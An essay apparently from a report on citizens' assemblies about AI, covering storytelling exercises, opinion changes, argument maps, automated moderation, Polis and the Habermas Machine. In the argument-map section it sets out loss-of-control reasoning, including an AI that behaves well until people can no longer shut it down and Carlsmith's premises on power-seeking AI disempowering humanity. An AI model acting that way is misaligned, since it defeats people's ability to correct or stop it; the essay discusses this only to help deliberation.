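The Brussels jurors had to judge a hypothetical system for deciding who would get electricity during a brownout, when there isn't enough for everyone. Nobody had chosen its data or designed its algorithm, so the researchers couldn't answer the jurors' repeated questions about how it would work.

The researchers asked jurors to imagine living with it instead. Jurors wrote utopian or dystopian stories of up to 15 lines, saying when and where each took place, who was there and what happened. An image generator then illustrated the stories. In another exercise, jurors had to decide which of two fictional households should have priority.

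To take an invented example, a juror might write about a woman whose insulin spoils because the system classed her flat as low priority and cut its power. Her story raises practical questions, such as what information the system had about her, whom she could call, and whether anyone could overrule it. Jurors can discuss these without knowing anything about algorithms. Two of the jury's seven principles address such problems: the system must not cut off power without checking the situation, and it must take users' objections into account.

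The other principles were less specific. One, for example, was that the system must redistribute in favour of the disadvantaged. Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that the list resembles the abstract principles that experts usually write. The study had no comparison jury that worked without stories, so we can't tell how much the stories contributed.

Fiction can mislead as well, because people may give one vivid case too much weight. In Snohomish, members acted out an emergency call in which an AI operator failed to understand that someone was having a heart attack. They then wrote recommendations based on the experience. KNKX describes one other scene, in which a resident confronts an official about data centres. Neither scene showed a benefit of AI, such as noticing a symptom that a tired human operator had missed.

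A panel on advanced AI would also need stories, because there are no past catastrophes to study. Organisers could ask opposing experts for one story each, such as one in which a developer loses control of a model and one in which an unnecessary pause delays a cure. Each author would mark the steps that the other side disputes. Members could then discuss which steps they believed and where somebody could have intervened, which is more useful than comparing how frightening the endings are. The stories shouldn't affect anyone's estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, because an author can describe an improbable event in as much detail as a probable one.

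### What the assemblies measured

None of the main publications on these events reports knowledge test results, a DQI score or a DRI score. Francesco Veri, who has published on the DRI, helped to organise the Swiss assembly, but its final report doesn't include a DRI score. The Brussels researchers surveyed jurors before and after, but their article doesn't give the results. There may be better evidence elsewhere. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*, mentions an independent evaluation that was nearly finished, and National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* says that FIDE North America, which specialises in such assemblies, would evaluate the Snohomish assembly.

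Only Belgium and Switzerland reported changes in opinion. Belgium's panel answered the same questions at the start and end, on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree).

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |

The organisers' claim that their figures "clearly confirm the transformative nature of citizen panels" is too strong. There was no control group, and the EU was completing its AI Act at around the same time, which might have reassured people anyway.

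The answers about employment are also hard to reconcile with what the panel wrote. By the end, the average member almost completely disagreed that AI threatened employment. Yet the panel warned in its first message of rising unemployment and a threat to many professions, and suggested a universal basic income in its third. Members may have meant that AI would be no threat if governments followed their advice, or a worried minority may have written those passages. Asking members for their reasons as well as their opinions could have shown which explanation was right.

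Swiss members also left with a more favourable view of AI, a statistically significant change. People at Meta's forums and in the Norwegian experiment became more positive about AI too. All these events dealt mainly with present-day uses, so the change may have come from the subject matter rather than from deliberation itself. In the Swiss exit survey, 39 members rated the process 10.1 out of 11 for respect and 9.8 for EPFL's neutrality. These scores are good evidence that members felt well treated, but much weaker evidence of balance, because members can't easily notice an argument that nobody has made.

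### Catastrophic risk

*People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) reports that panel members had wanted to hear more about "practical safety systems to address AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction". None of their seven recommendations mentions such weapons, though a global governing body could deal with them.

Belgium's panel discussed AI in war. It wanted humans to keep ultimate responsibility and called for global agreements on AI, citing those on nuclear weapons and landmines as precedents. Some of its reasoning was thin. It suggested that AI systems, being rational and unemotional, might sometimes choose to stay out of a conflict. The panel accepted that machines make mistakes, but it didn't consider whether a system might pursue goals that its owners never intended.

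In Switzerland, more survey respondents were worried about uncontrollable AI (63%) than about job losses (59%), yet work became one of the assembly's five issues and control did not. Control appears only in the preamble, where members ask for limits on AI's ability to make decisions autonomously. Members may have thought the risk was small, or that Switzerland could do little about it. Or perhaps no expert raised it, since EPFL's summary of the talks covers the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs, digital sovereignty, data security and regulation, but not loss of control.

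No published recommendation from the People's Panel, Belgium, Switzerland or Brussels mentions human extinction, and Snohomish's remit covered only the county's own use of AI. These assemblies therefore offer experience in running assemblies on AI, but almost no evidence about what an informed public would want done about the most severe risks.

### Strong and weak recommendations

The People's Panel's recommendations include good examples of both. One is "a ‘black box flight recorder’ approach to AI models", which would protect companies' intellectual property but allow the record to be shared when something goes wrong. Another is "inclusive collaboration, to set out a vision of life" in which AI enhances and balances human needs.

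The flight recorder is the stronger proposal because it specifies a mechanism and when it would be used, and addresses an objection that companies would certainly raise. A regulator could start work on it, and anyone could check two years later whether it existed. Nobody would object to the "vision of life", but there would be no way to tell whether a government had delivered it. The flight recorder proposal still needs to specify who would keep the records and what counts as going wrong.

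Snohomish did well by this test. Its members recommended, for instance, that staff disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and the council has the power to require that. The Swiss proposals usually name an institution or a policy but don't resolve the main difficulty. For example, the assembly wanted to tax providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, but didn't say how officials would separate those losses from others. Many of the Belgian panel's messages are general, which is unsurprising because the organisers asked for a vision instead of recommendations, on the grounds that technical details would soon be out of date.

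Reasons are harder to assess because most of the lists give only conclusions. Belgium's report is the exception. It explains its reasoning, so readers who disagree can see what to dispute. For example, it argues that the EU should treat deepfakes as high risk because they make people distrust reliable information as well as false information.

### Who briefs the members

Someone has to choose an assembly's first experts before its members know enough to object to the choice. AI companies employ many of the specialists who know the newest models best, so excluding everyone with a commercial interest would deprive members of important evidence.

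Universities that host assemblies can also have a stake in what they recommend. The EPFL AI Center organised and partly funded the Swiss assembly, and one of its professors gave the opening presentation and spoke again the next day. Members later proposed lasting public funding for AI research, giving EPFL as their first example. The Edinburgh event called for long-term funding to match the national importance of a supercomputer that the university hosts. Neither host was well placed to present the case for spending the money on something else, though there is no sign that either pushed for these proposals, and both proposals may well be right.

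One remedy is an oversight group that checks the process, ideally including the briefing and the list of speakers. Belgium's committee had seven members and met four times. One member worked for Microsoft, as did two of the speakers and experts consulted. No member represented an organisation that campaigns on AI safety. But the panel still described AI monopolies as a danger to democracy and named OpenAI, in which Microsoft has invested heavily, as a company where power was concentrated. That counts against the suspicion that Microsoft controlled the outcome. A committee on advanced AI should still include critics of AI companies as well as their staff, and let any member add a short dissent to the briefing.

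A second remedy is to call witnesses from opposing sides. In South Korea's reactor poll, each side wrote its own chapter and answered questions about the other's claims. But the two sides may share an assumption. A safety researcher who wants a pause and a company scientist who doesn't may both expect AI to surpass humans within a few years, so members should also hear from someone who doubts it. Hearing one witness from each side can also make a lopsided dispute look even. To reduce this problem, organisers could tell members how common each view is among specialists, and how the survey behind those figures chose its experts.

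Organisers can also let members choose some of the witnesses. In Belgium, members set the questions and themes, and speakers responded to them. Snohomish's members noticed that county staff were missing, which suggests that lay people can spot a gap in a list of speakers. They are less able to fill it, because they can only ask for people they have heard of. On AI, those will mostly be company founders and writers of popular books. It would help to give members a long list of candidates, with each person's employer, funding and position on the main disputes. It would also help to leave some speaking slots open until the second weekend, when members know what they still need to find out.

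The case for all three remedies rests on plausible arguments and single examples, as none of these assemblies compared different ways of choosing experts. Organisers could test briefings by varying their order. They would split the members randomly into two halves, give each half a different one of two rival briefings, and survey everyone before they read the other. If the halves disagreed at first but not by the last weekend, the hearings and discussion had probably corrected for the effect of the first briefing. An assembly of 40 could detect only a large effect. If answers on a scale from 0 to 10 had a standard deviation of 2.5, the halves' average answers would have to differ by about 1.6 points to be statistically significant, so several assemblies would need to run the same test and pool their results.

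## Argument maps

Over several days of hearings and discussion, assembly members can easily lose track of which objection answered which claim. An argument map diagrams these connections, so that members can examine one step at a time and notice which steps nobody has challenged. It should be most useful for arguments with many steps, such as the case for worrying about loss of control.

### The parts of a map

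The basic unit of a map is a *claim*, a single statement that people can accept or reject. A *supporting reason* is one or more claims that make another claim more believable, and an *objection* makes it less believable. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes software that draws reasons under a green bracket marked "because" and objections under a red one marked "however".

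Some claims support a conclusion only in combination. These are *joint premises*, and the software groups them under one bracket. A small map about loss of control could look like this:

- *Claim:* Highly capable AI could escape human control.
  - *Joint premise A:* Developers may build a highly capable system with goals they did not intend.
  - *Joint premise B:* People may be unable to correct that system or shut it down.
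    - *Objection to B:* Developers would see it misbehave and shut it down early.
      - *Reply:* A system with long-term goals might behave well until people could no longer stop it.

The reason needs both premises. If B is false, people can switch off a system with bad goals. If A is false, the system does what its developers intended, and nobody needs to switch it off. A successful objection to either premise therefore defeats the whole reason. If A and B were independent reasons, defeating one would leave the other supporting the claim.

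Drawing the map also exposes an unstated assumption that a system with unintended goals would resist correction. Cullen and colleagues put such assumptions in boxes with dashed borders. This one matters because specialists such as Hinton and LeCun disagree about it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

An argument map can also show a probability for each premise. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke the case for worry into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gave each a probability. He wrote them as a list, but a map would show them as joint premises under one bracket.

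| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would achieve | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
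| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces what civilisation could become | 95% | 5.1% |

For two claims, the rule is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Applying it across Carlsmith's six premises gives an overall estimate of about 5%. Carlsmith called his figures unstable, and his low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note doesn't give new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had changed his mind about.

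People can use the numbers to find where they disagree. Someone who accepts all of Carlsmith's figures except the third, which she puts at 10%, gets a total of 1.3%. She and Carlsmith should discuss how hard it is to build safe systems, and can skip the other premises. Someone who is certain of the first two premises but keeps the other four figures gets about 10%.

Argument maps also make evidence easier to organise. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets Carlsmith's premises beside its own, slightly different claims, so readers can see which step of the argument a finding is relevant to.

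### Does multiplying mislead?

Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can make the final estimate too low. Suppose someone never feels sure enough to give any premise more than 90%. With six premises, her final estimate can't exceed 53%. Splitting the same argument into twelve premises lowers that limit to 28%, although it doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely.

When judging a premise, people may also fail to imagine that the earlier ones have come true. Carlsmith's fifth premise is about a world in which AI systems have already done over a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. Anyone who judges it with today's world in mind will probably give it too low a probability. Someone who gave 50% to each of six premises that deserved 75% would get a combined probability of 1.6% instead of 18%.

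The product also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts this, treats his figure as a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two. His argument does not cover catastrophic misuse by people.

A short argument can hide conditions that still have to hold, so using fewer premises is only a partial solution. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. That agreement is weak evidence, since he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and deliberately kept his numbers consistent. A better test would use people who had seen neither version. Organisers could randomly give half of an assembly three premises and the other half six. If the halves reached very different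 overall probabilities, the numbers would depend heavily on the format, and the assembly shouldn't publish them.

People can also make the opposite mistake of finding a long story convincing and forgetting that each uncertain step makes it less likely. Because either mistake is possible, it is worth asking members for an overall estimate before they see the product of the step probabilities, then asking them to explain any gap between the two.

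### Better understanding

Most of the evidence that maps improve reasoning comes from teaching. Cullen and colleagues studied 105 Princeton students who took a 12-week seminar on mapping arguments from philosophy papers. The students answered 2.6 more questions correctly on the logical reasoning section of the American law school admission test after the seminar than before it, while 56 students who didn't take the seminar gained 0.5. The difference was 0.71 standard deviations, which is large for a course. In a separate comparison, a grader who didn't know who had taken the seminar gave its students' essays higher marks for understanding and accuracy.

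The students were not randomly assigned, and the comparison group received no training in analysing arguments. The gain could therefore have come from the teaching, the feedback or about 100 hours of practice rather than the diagrams. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this and note that other recent studies found only slight gains on the same test.

Clearing House Unterricht (2023), which summarises education research at the Technical University of Munich, gives a benchmark gain of 0.30 standard deviations for teaching critical thinking by any method. According to *The Effectiveness of Instruction in Critical Thinking*, the largest gains have come mainly from courses built on computer-assisted mapping. But *Charting the field* (2025), a review of 45 studies in higher education, reports little strong evidence and few large controlled experiments.

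In *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains*, Van Gelder (2006), who helped to develop a mapping course in Melbourne, attributes the disappointing results to how outsiders test the method. He argues that they usually leave out an essential ingredient, above all large amounts of good practice. If he is right, assemblies may be too short to benefit much from mapping, since they last only a few days. Crudele and Raffaghelli, in *Promoting Critical Thinking Through Argument Mapping*, reported gains among Italian students after only four days, but they had no comparison group.

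Clearing House Unterricht summarises a meta-analysis of software that supports argument between students, with 1,235 students in total. The software improved their argumentation by 0.39 standard deviations but had no effect on their knowledge of the subject, so an assembly that maps the dispute about AI still needs a good briefing.

### Less repetition and calmer discussion

The Deliberatorium, which Mark Klein developed at MIT, is an online map that hundreds of people can build together. Users post questions, possible answers, criteria for a good answer, and arguments for and against, and they rate one another's posts. In *The Medium is the Message*, Klein (2025) explains that each point has one logical place, so people can check whether someone has already made their point. They can also see gaps, such as an answer with no arguments under it.

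In 2012 Klein and colleagues tested the Deliberatorium, an online argument map, with supporters of the Italian Democratic Party, who spent three weeks discussing electoral reform. Participedia's *Combined Application of Deliberatorium and Doparie in Italy* (2015) reports that 640 people enrolled. The researchers divided them into four balanced groups, two using the map and two using an ordinary forum.

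| | Map | Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 78 | 290 |
| Arguments per idea | More than twice as many as the forum | Fewer than half as many as the map |
| Moderators' time | 42 hours | 3 hours |
| Time to turn the result into a map | None | 160 hours |

The map concentrated discussion on fewer ideas, perhaps because people repeated each other less, or because people with new ideas found the map too much trouble to use. The forum had nearly four times as many ideas, so it may have produced more arguments in total. The map saved work overall only if the organisers wanted a map at the end.

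Accounts of the trial also differ. In *Supporting Argumentation in Online Political Debate* (2018), Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues found more activity in the forum than on the map, and forum users thought they had collaborated better. Klein, Spada and Paulson later described engagement as similar, but reported more interactions and a more respectful tone on the map. In both accounts, the map reduced self-referential arguments, so its users seem to have paid more attention to one another.

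A later randomised trial gives clearer evidence on tone. Klein had two groups of more than 400 people each discuss newspaper articles without moderators, one on the map and the other on a forum. On a scale from 0 to 1, software rated the average post's toxicity at 0.14 on the map and 0.19 on the forum. Klein's explanation is that forum users exaggerate to get noticed, whereas a point on a map stays visible however calmly its author puts it. This is plausible, but the software is crude. It gave a low score to a sarcastic remark about someone being a "quote unquote expert".

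Kialo, a public debate website, also arranges arguments for and against a claim in a branching tree. *AM4DSP* (Elguendouze, Anastasiou and colleagues, 2025) mentions it as a visual debate platform and as a source of labelled arguments for training software. Neither use is a test of whether people who debate on Kialo reason better than people on a forum.

### Better conclusions

The Italian trial could not show whether maps lead to better conclusions, because questions about electoral law have no agreed right answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, used puzzles with right answers. They randomly assigned 204 people to read a language model's reasoning as a map or as text with the same content. A third of the explanations supported a wrong answer.

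On hard verbal puzzles, people who saw argument maps followed the model's wrong answers 20 percentage points less often and replaced them with the right answer 18 points more often. Maps made no reliable difference on easy verbal puzzles. On visual puzzles, people who saw maps corrected errors 23 points less often.

Arguments about AI risk resemble the hard verbal puzzles, which is encouraging. But in those puzzles, people worked out things like the order of seven objects, and all the information they needed was on the screen. A map can help a panel notice that a conclusion doesn't follow, but it can't show whether people would be able to shut down a system that nobody has built yet.

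Argument maps helped with verbal puzzles mainly among people who enjoy demanding thinking. Participants who used maps for these puzzles caught more errors than those who read text but were less satisfied, so an organiser who judged maps by an exit survey might drop them despite their benefit.

### The costs

Argument maps need moderators to keep them in order. In the Italian trial, ten moderators checked that each post made a single point and was in the right place before other users could rate it. They did most of this work in the first week, while people were learning the system. Moderators also gain influence, because people are less likely to read an argument that has been moved to a remote branch.

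Of the 640 people who signed up, only 373 logged in and only 194 posted anything. They were supporters of one party, and two thirds were men. A randomly chosen panel would include people with less interest in politics and less experience with software, so it would need more help.

Maps can also strip out personal testimony. Suppose a nurse tells a panel on AI that a monitoring system missed a patient's decline, and that nobody on the ward knew how to overrule it. On the map this might become "staff may be unable to override AI". The short version is easier to compare with other claims, but it loses the details that made her account credible, and panel members can no longer ask what the staff had tried. Organisers could attach her full account to the claim.

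A map also cannot settle how much each claim should count. Ana and Ben could approve every box in a map about the two-year pause and still vote differently because their priorities differ. Rating the importance of each claim would reveal that difference, but it would not show that either of them is wrong.

### Maps drafted by language models

Software can reduce the editing work by finding claims in ordinary text and linking them, but researchers disagree about how well it does this. Behrendt and colleagues report that models extract the structure of online discussions with high precision, while *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) says that no robust solution exists for extracting arguments from text.

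This is partly because some texts are much easier than others. Elguendouze and colleagues trained software for the discussion platform BCause and measured its performance with F1, a score that is 1 when perfect and falls when the software misses or mislabels items.

| Task | F1 |
|---|---|
| Telling whether a post states a position or gives evidence | 0.89 |
| Telling whether one post supports or attacks another | 0.90 |
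| Finding claims and premises in persuasive essays | 0.90 |
| Finding claims and premises in American presidential debates | 0.47 |

An assembly's discussions are more like the debates than the essays, because people interrupt one another and leave reasons unstated. The low score probably understates what current systems can do, since the researchers chose small, free models to keep running costs down. But even software that got 90% of links right would make about 20 errors in a map with 200 links, and a single error could turn an objection into a supporting reason.

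More capable models make argument maps with fewer structural faults, but the maps can still contain false claims. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 produce 180 maps explaining answers to puzzles and found structural faults in only 2.8%. They had asked for 60 of the maps to defend wrong answers, and of those, 43% contained false or invented evidence and 50% contained a wrong inference. They had already improved their instructions after seeing earlier mistakes, so a first attempt on a new subject would probably have more errors.

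*Glassbox* (2026) found that producing maps of models' own reasoning left accuracy roughly unchanged. Such a map shows the reasons in a model's output, which may differ from the process that produced its answer. An AI-drafted map of the loss-of-control debate therefore needs checking against sources, even if it looks orderly.

*BCause* (2025) describes a tool that turns recordings of live events into arguments for online debate. Organisers can set the number of positions, the number of arguments for each, and the balance between the two sides. An organiser who asks for three arguments on each side could make a lopsided meeting look evenly divided.

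### Where a map fits

The briefing is the safest place for an assembly to start using argument maps. Experts on opposing sides could draft one map together, agree on the wording of each claim, and mark the claims they dispute. Members would only have to read the map, which takes far less training than building one.

Members should first talk freely, because the Italian forum produced far more ideas than the map did. Between sessions, a trained editor could add the members' points to a map and ask them to correct it. The facilitator could then plan the next session around gaps in the map that the Discourse Quality Index would miss. For example, if nobody had objected to the claim that a pause would reduce the risk, the facilitator could ask a witness for the best objection.

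The assembly's report could include the part of the map that supports each recommendation. If the assembly had backed a pause because it believed foreign developers were more than two years behind, officials could see that they should reconsider the recommendation once the gap closed.

In a written consultation, software could draft an argument map from thousands of responses, and staff could check a random sample of the map's claims and links against the original responses. The map lists each point once, however many people made it, so staff would need to report separately how many people made each point and how those people came to respond.

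## Moderated forums and discussion mediated by AI

An argument map can show that nobody has answered a claim, but someone, usually a facilitator (also called a moderator), still has to get the group to answer it. Software can now do much of a moderator's work, and some systems also draft a statement on the group's behalf.

### What a moderator does

In a discussion of the two-year pause, a moderator would *share out turns* so that Femi's long speeches didn't crowd out quieter members. She would *ask for reasons* when Erin said only that the law should pass. If nobody had mentioned patients waiting for new medicines, she might *bring in the missing view*. She would *enforce civility* if someone called Chris an industry mouthpiece.

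These tasks can conflict with neutrality, because a moderator who asks about the patients has helped one side. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab therefore tells its moderators not to express opinions, add outside information or correct false statements, according to the summary of its guidelines in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026). Under these rules, a moderator who knew that AI companies test their models could not correct Femi's claim to the contrary, and would have to hope that another member or an expert did.

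### Moderated and unmoderated groups

The best evidence for moderation comes from groups whose members already agree. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) reports an experiment with two camps of people, divided by their attitude to a linguistic minority. Researchers randomly assigned the members of each camp to talk freely or to follow deliberative rules, which a trained facilitator enforced. The free discussions made opinions more extreme, as Sunstein's theory predicts, but the discussions with rules did not. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, so many small groups discussing AI will also lean one way. The experiment can't show whether the rules would have worked without a facilitator to enforce them.

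Moderation can also make participation more equal. In *Moderator Chatbot for Deliberative Discussion*, Kim, Eun and colleagues (2021) found that group members contributed more evenly when a chatbot facilitated. The group's conclusion was also closer to members' individual views, which suggests that fewer people went along with a view they didn't hold.

*Matching Facilitation Methods to Deliberative Purposes* compares three methods, using 17 residents of the German city of Magdeburg who discussed how to make the centre better for pedestrians. In a group of five with no facilitator, one man proposed the procedure and then took 31% of the speaking time, when an equal share would have been 20%. A second group, whose facilitator concentrated on drawing people out, included its members better and revealed more differences. Members of a third group, whose facilitator mixed several techniques, were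 more satisfied. Because each method was tried with only one group, the personalities involved could explain all of these results.

There is less evidence on learning. Wyss and Beste reported in 2017 that automated facilitation improved interaction in online forums but helped only certain types of participants learn and had undesirable effects on others.

People may also resent moderation. Perrault and Zhang (2019), in *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity*, had 510 people in Singapore discuss population policy online. Participants thought the procedure was less fair and the resulting policy less legitimate when there was more moderation. The study measured participants' impressions, not the quality of their arguments, so it doesn't contradict the other studies. Together, the results favour a few clear rules over frequent intervention, though no experiment here compared the two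 directly.

### Stanford's automated moderator

Stanford's online platform uses software instead of a conventional moderator. Groups of eight to 15 people talk by video, and the software applies rules that everyone can see. Gelauff and his co-authors, who built the platform, explain how it performs a moderator's tasks.

| Task | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Sharing out turns | Puts speakers in a visible queue and gives each 45 seconds; anyone can interrupt for 15 seconds, which stops the speaker's clock |
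| Encouraging quiet members | Sends a private prompt to anyone who has been silent for about three minutes, and to everyone if nobody speaks for 20 seconds |
| Bringing in missing views | Tracks which arguments from the briefing the group has discussed least, and puts them in some of the prompts |
| Keeping to time | Lets members vote privately to move on, and usually ends a topic once it has run 20% over |
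| Enforcing civility | Scores a live transcript for abusive language, polls the other members and alerts a human supervisor |

In a one-hour session, instructions and choosing questions for the experts take about 20 minutes. In a group of ten, that leaves each participant four minutes, or about five 45-second turns. At an ordinary speaking pace, a turn is roughly 110 words, which is enough to challenge one premise about loss of control but hardly enough to explain why an AI system might behave well until nobody could stop it.

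The developers also tried a weighted queue, which divided time slightly more equally. In early tests, people preferred the simple queue because they could see how it worked. As in Singapore, they seem to have cared about how the process looked as well as what it achieved.

More than 30,000 people had used the platform by the end of 2025, including 7,863 from 32 countries in a single event. The October 2026 chapter by Gelauff and colleagues describes the platform's design but doesn't test it. The software skips some prompts at random so that the developers can estimate whether prompts work, but the chapter gives no estimate.

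The strongest test so far took place in Finland in 2023. *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, describes how organisers randomly assigned 671 people to discuss drug policy and fuel taxes in person with human moderators, by video with human moderators, or on the platform. Gelauff and colleagues report that opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three conditions. Sitra's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* reports that views moved towards a more liberal drug policy. A later audio-only trial in Nepal had mostly similar results.

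The Finnish trial had a little over 200 people in each condition, so it could easily have missed a difference of less than about a fifth of a standard deviation. It suggests that software can stand in for a human moderator, but it had no unmoderated condition, so it doesn't show that the groups needed a moderator of either kind. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports that 962 Americans rated the platform at least as highly as participants in other events had rated human moderators, but this comparison is weaker because the people and the events were different.

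Its biggest limitation for a debate about AI is that the prompts can raise only arguments that organisers have vetted, so they will never include a route to catastrophe that the briefing leaves out. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot that identifies missing arguments and adds them to the discussion. The bot widened the range of arguments even when people knew it was an AI system. A similar bot could make the case for faster development in the many small groups where nobody else would. But someone would have to check its arguments, and its designers would partly decide what counts as missing.

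### Polis

Polis is an open-source website that can handle thousands of people because they never talk to one another. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on statements by others. The software groups people who vote alike into clusters and identifies which statements divide the clusters and which have support in all of them. Sitra, a Finnish public innovation fund, attracted 18,000 people to a four-week exercise in 2023, and its *What do you think about AI, Finland?* introduces a later round on AI.

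Polis can find statements with broad support by multiplying the rates of agreement in each cluster of participants. In a hypothetical example, one cluster has 800 participants who are worried about AI and the other has 200 who are enthusiastic.

| Statement | Worried cluster | Enthusiastic cluster | Everyone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Developers should pause for two years" | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 |
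| "Independent laboratories should test models before release" | 75% | 70% | 74% | 0.53 |

An ordinary poll would show the two proposals tied at 74%. The product shows that only testing has support on both sides, which is valuable to a government that wants a rule to last.

*Habermolt* (2026) describes Polis as a way to show how participants disagree instead of distilling their views into a single statement. But nobody on Polis has to give a reason or answer an objection, so it isn't deliberation. As in an ordinary poll, people can cast identical votes for different reasons. A statement can also get support from every cluster because it is vague, as "AI should benefit everyone" surely would. When anyone can join, 18,000 participants are no more representative than the 36,553 questionnaires from *GM Nation?* were.

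Polis is more useful before a deliberation than in place of one. Organisers could use it to find out what concerns people, then give a randomly selected panel the statements on which the clusters of participants disagree.

### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built with academic colleagues, drafts a statement that a group can endorse. It copies a mediator who meets each party privately before making a proposal. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the procedure:

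1. *Private opinions.* Each member of a group of about five writes up to 200 words on a question such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?"
2. *Candidate statements.* A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. *Predicted rankings.* A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. *Aggregation.* The system combines the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, and shows the group the leading candidates. Members rank these themselves to choose a winner.
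5. *Critiques.* Each member privately writes what is wrong with the winner.
6. *Revision.* The system drafts new statements in the light of the critiques and repeats the selection. Members rank the results and then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

How members' preferences are combined matters because a language model tends to produce near-duplicate statements. Suppose three members want compulsory testing and two want a pause, and the model drafts one statement for a pause and three almost identical ones for testing. If each supporter of testing votes for a different version, the pause wins with two votes. Rankings prevent this because each version of the testing statement beats the pause three to two when compared head to head.

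Across all their experiments, Tessler and colleagues recruited 5,734 people in Britain.

| Question | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do people prefer its statements to a human mediator's? | 439 | Yes, 56% to 44% |
| Do people prefer the revised statement to the first one? | 1,692 | Yes, in 64% to 68% of choices |
| Does just reading one another's opinions reduce division? | 372 | No |
| Do the main results hold in a representative sample? | 200 | Yes |

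The 56% is a modest lead over human mediators who were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, not professionals. These mediators also had no chance to revise their statements after critiques. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the analysis controlled for length. A separate group of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

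Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by the gap between the percentages of a group on each side. A group split three to two scores 20, and a group split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points after mediation, which is equivalent to one person in a three-to-two group joining the majority in one of every five discussions. This effect may not depend on AI, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when the human mediator's statement won.

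The machine's statements reflected minority views as well as majority ones. In groups that disagreed, minorities made up 29% of the members, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Majorities still gained members more often than minorities did.

The 200 people in the representative sample met online for three one-hour sessions in 2023. Tessler and colleagues call this a virtual citizens' assembly, but it had no expert testimony or fact-finding. Opinions moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. For instance, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter Britain rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't move.

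*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up essay by several of the same researchers, cites this assembly as a replication. The results held with a better sample, which is reassuring, but the same team ran both studies. A comparison of the machine with professional mediators, run by an outside team, would be much stronger evidence. The system ran on Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, and current models would probably write better statements.

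Tessler and colleagues tested only small groups, though they expect the method to work with hundreds of people. *Habermolt* notes that participants would still have to read, write and return as the discussion developed. It explores letting AI representatives do this for them. That would be risky at present, because *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* found that agents built from real participants' survey answers failed to reproduce how opinion changed in South Korea's reactor poll.

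### Is an agreed statement better justified?

Ana, Ben, Chris and Dana could all endorse the sentence "AI should develop at a pace that keeps people safe without holding back its benefits," but a government would learn nothing from it because it leaves out everything the four disagree about. A more useful statement would be: "We agree that a lower risk of catastrophe counts in favour of a pause and that delayed medicines count against it. We disagree about whether foreign developers would catch up within two years." This records a meta-consensus and identifies a factual question that officials could investigate.

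Tessler and colleagues say that a statement from the Habermas Machine may reflect a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a settled disagreement. But the system selects the statement it predicts group members will rank highest, which may not be the most informative one.

The system also doesn't check facts, so a statement may repeat a false belief that every member shares. The critiques test the statement against objections, which is an advantage over a poll. But members write their opinions and critiques in private, so Ben would see Chris's objection only in the model's paraphrase and couldn't question him about it.

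Some critics reject consensus as the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas never wanted deliberation structured towards consensus in this way. It also reports Palomo Hernández's point that the choices of target, training data and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in a discussion. Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation may lose some of what people gain from meeting.

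Participants may learn less if an AI drafts their common position for them. In a Finnish experiment that Setälä and colleagues reported in 2010, groups that had to reach a consensus learned more than groups that decided by secret ballot, possibly because they had to work out a common position themselves.

Organisers could test this by randomly assigning some groups to write their own statement with a human moderator and others to use the machine. Every member would take a knowledge test and the Deliberative Reason Index survey before and after the discussion. Afterwards, members would also state the best objection to their own view. If the groups using the machine agreed more but did no better on these measures, their agreement would be weak evidence of better-justified views.

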